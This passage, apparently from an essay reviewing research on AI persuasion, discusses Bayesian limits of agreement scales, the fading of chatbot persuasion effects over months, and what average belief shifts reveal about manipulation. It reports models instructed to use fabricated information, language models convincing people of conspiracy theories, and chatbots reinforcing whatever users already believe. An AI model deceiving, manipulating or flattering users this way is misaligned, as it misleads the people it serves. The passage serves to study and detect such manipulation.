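The theory is about probabilities, but most experiments on political persuasion measure how much people agree with a policy. Someone who rates her agreement at 70 isn't saying that anything has a 70% chance of being true.

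Bayes plausibility doesn't apply to agreement ratings. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy works. She rates her agreement at 20 if she thinks the chance is below 50%, and at 80 otherwise. A campaign that used the prosecutor's best rule would raise her belief to 50% in 60% of cases and lower it to zero in the rest. Her average belief would stay at 30%, but her average agreement would rise from 20 to 56. Average agreement is guaranteed to stay the same only if agreement is a linear function of belief.

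A rise in average agreement doesn't show that people broke Bayes' rule, even if their priors were accurate. Conversations can also change how much people care about a policy's different effects, which the standard model treats as fixed.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, put both kinds of answer on one scale. Their 304 participants rated the probability that factual claims were true and their agreement with opinions, before and after reading an AI response. They couldn't set the slider to 50%, so they had to take a side. A completely undecided participant had to choose 49 or 51, and could appear to switch sides by choosing the other number the second time.

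Wu and colleagues therefore measured changes in the strength of people's views separately from changes of side. They also asked people which side they thought the AI had taken. Many who moved against the AI had misunderstood its position, so what looks like resistance may come from someone who was trying to follow its advice.

### What remains after weeks or months

Most trials measure beliefs immediately after the conversation. The studies that contacted people again found very different rates of fading.

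| Study | Time after the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 UK trial, GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| 2025 election trials | More than a month | About a third |
| 2026 trial with expert humans, AI group | 5–10 months | 14% |
| 2024 conspiracy-belief trial | Two months | Nearly all |

In the 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points among participants who returned for a follow-up, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. The AI's lead shrank from more than 5 points to 1.5. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, the AI initially raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers, out of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

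A control group is especially important over such long periods, because news and events can change everyone's views. A participant's original rating is still her prior, but it is no longer a good estimate of what she would believe now if she had not had the conversation.

The fading is difficult to explain if people updated correctly on the AI's arguments, because a Bayesian expects her new belief to stay the same on average, so it should not fade predictably. People may instead have forgotten the arguments, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They may also have mistaken a one-sided case for a balanced one and later heard the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to attribute to inattentive or obliging answers. This is a good argument about the part of the effect that lasted, but it does little to rule out such answers as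 a cause of the part that faded.

The conspiracy results come from an earlier trial that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024. One possible reason for the difference is that people regularly hear new arguments about policies, but rarely hear a detailed reply to a debunking of a conspiracy theory they believe. The available trials don't test this explanation.

### What an average shift can say about manipulation

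When researchers randomly assign people to conversations with a chatbot, a difference in average belief shows the direction and rough size of the conversations' effect. It doesn't show whether the chatbot informed people or manipulated them, because honest evidence can also shift the average belief, as the examples with mistaken priors showed.

The number of factual claims a persuader makes predicts persuasion well, but the accuracy of those claims matters much less. In the 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with belief change. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, so asking people whether a chatbot misled them can't replace checking its claims.

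A chatbot's persuasiveness doesn't necessarily come from false claims, though. In the 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. Someone looking only at the average shift would not have detected the instruction.

Researchers can more easily judge whether a change in belief is good when they know the right answer. The fall in conspiracy beliefs is good to the extent that the theories are false, and Costello and colleagues show that it depended mainly on evidence and argument. But Costello and others reported in January 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories, and an equally large shift in that direction would be harmful. Most policy questions have no agreed answer that would tell researchers which direction is better.

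An average change in belief near zero doesn't rule out manipulation. A chatbot that reinforces whatever each user already believes can raise some people's confidence in a claim and lower other people's by the same amount. Most persuasion trials would miss this because they assign the chatbot a side in advance and measure movement toward that side.

Researchers can learn more by comparing a chatbot with a version that lacks only the suspect feature, such as the instruction to manipulate. They can also compare the chatbot's effect with how people's views change when they are well informed. *DeliberationBench*, which Shen and colleagues cite, found that language models tended to move political opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which people read briefing materials and discuss an issue before giving their views again. This baseline can be used even when there is no agreed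 right answer, but it depends on the organizers' choice of materials, and a chatbot could move people in the same direction by misleading them.
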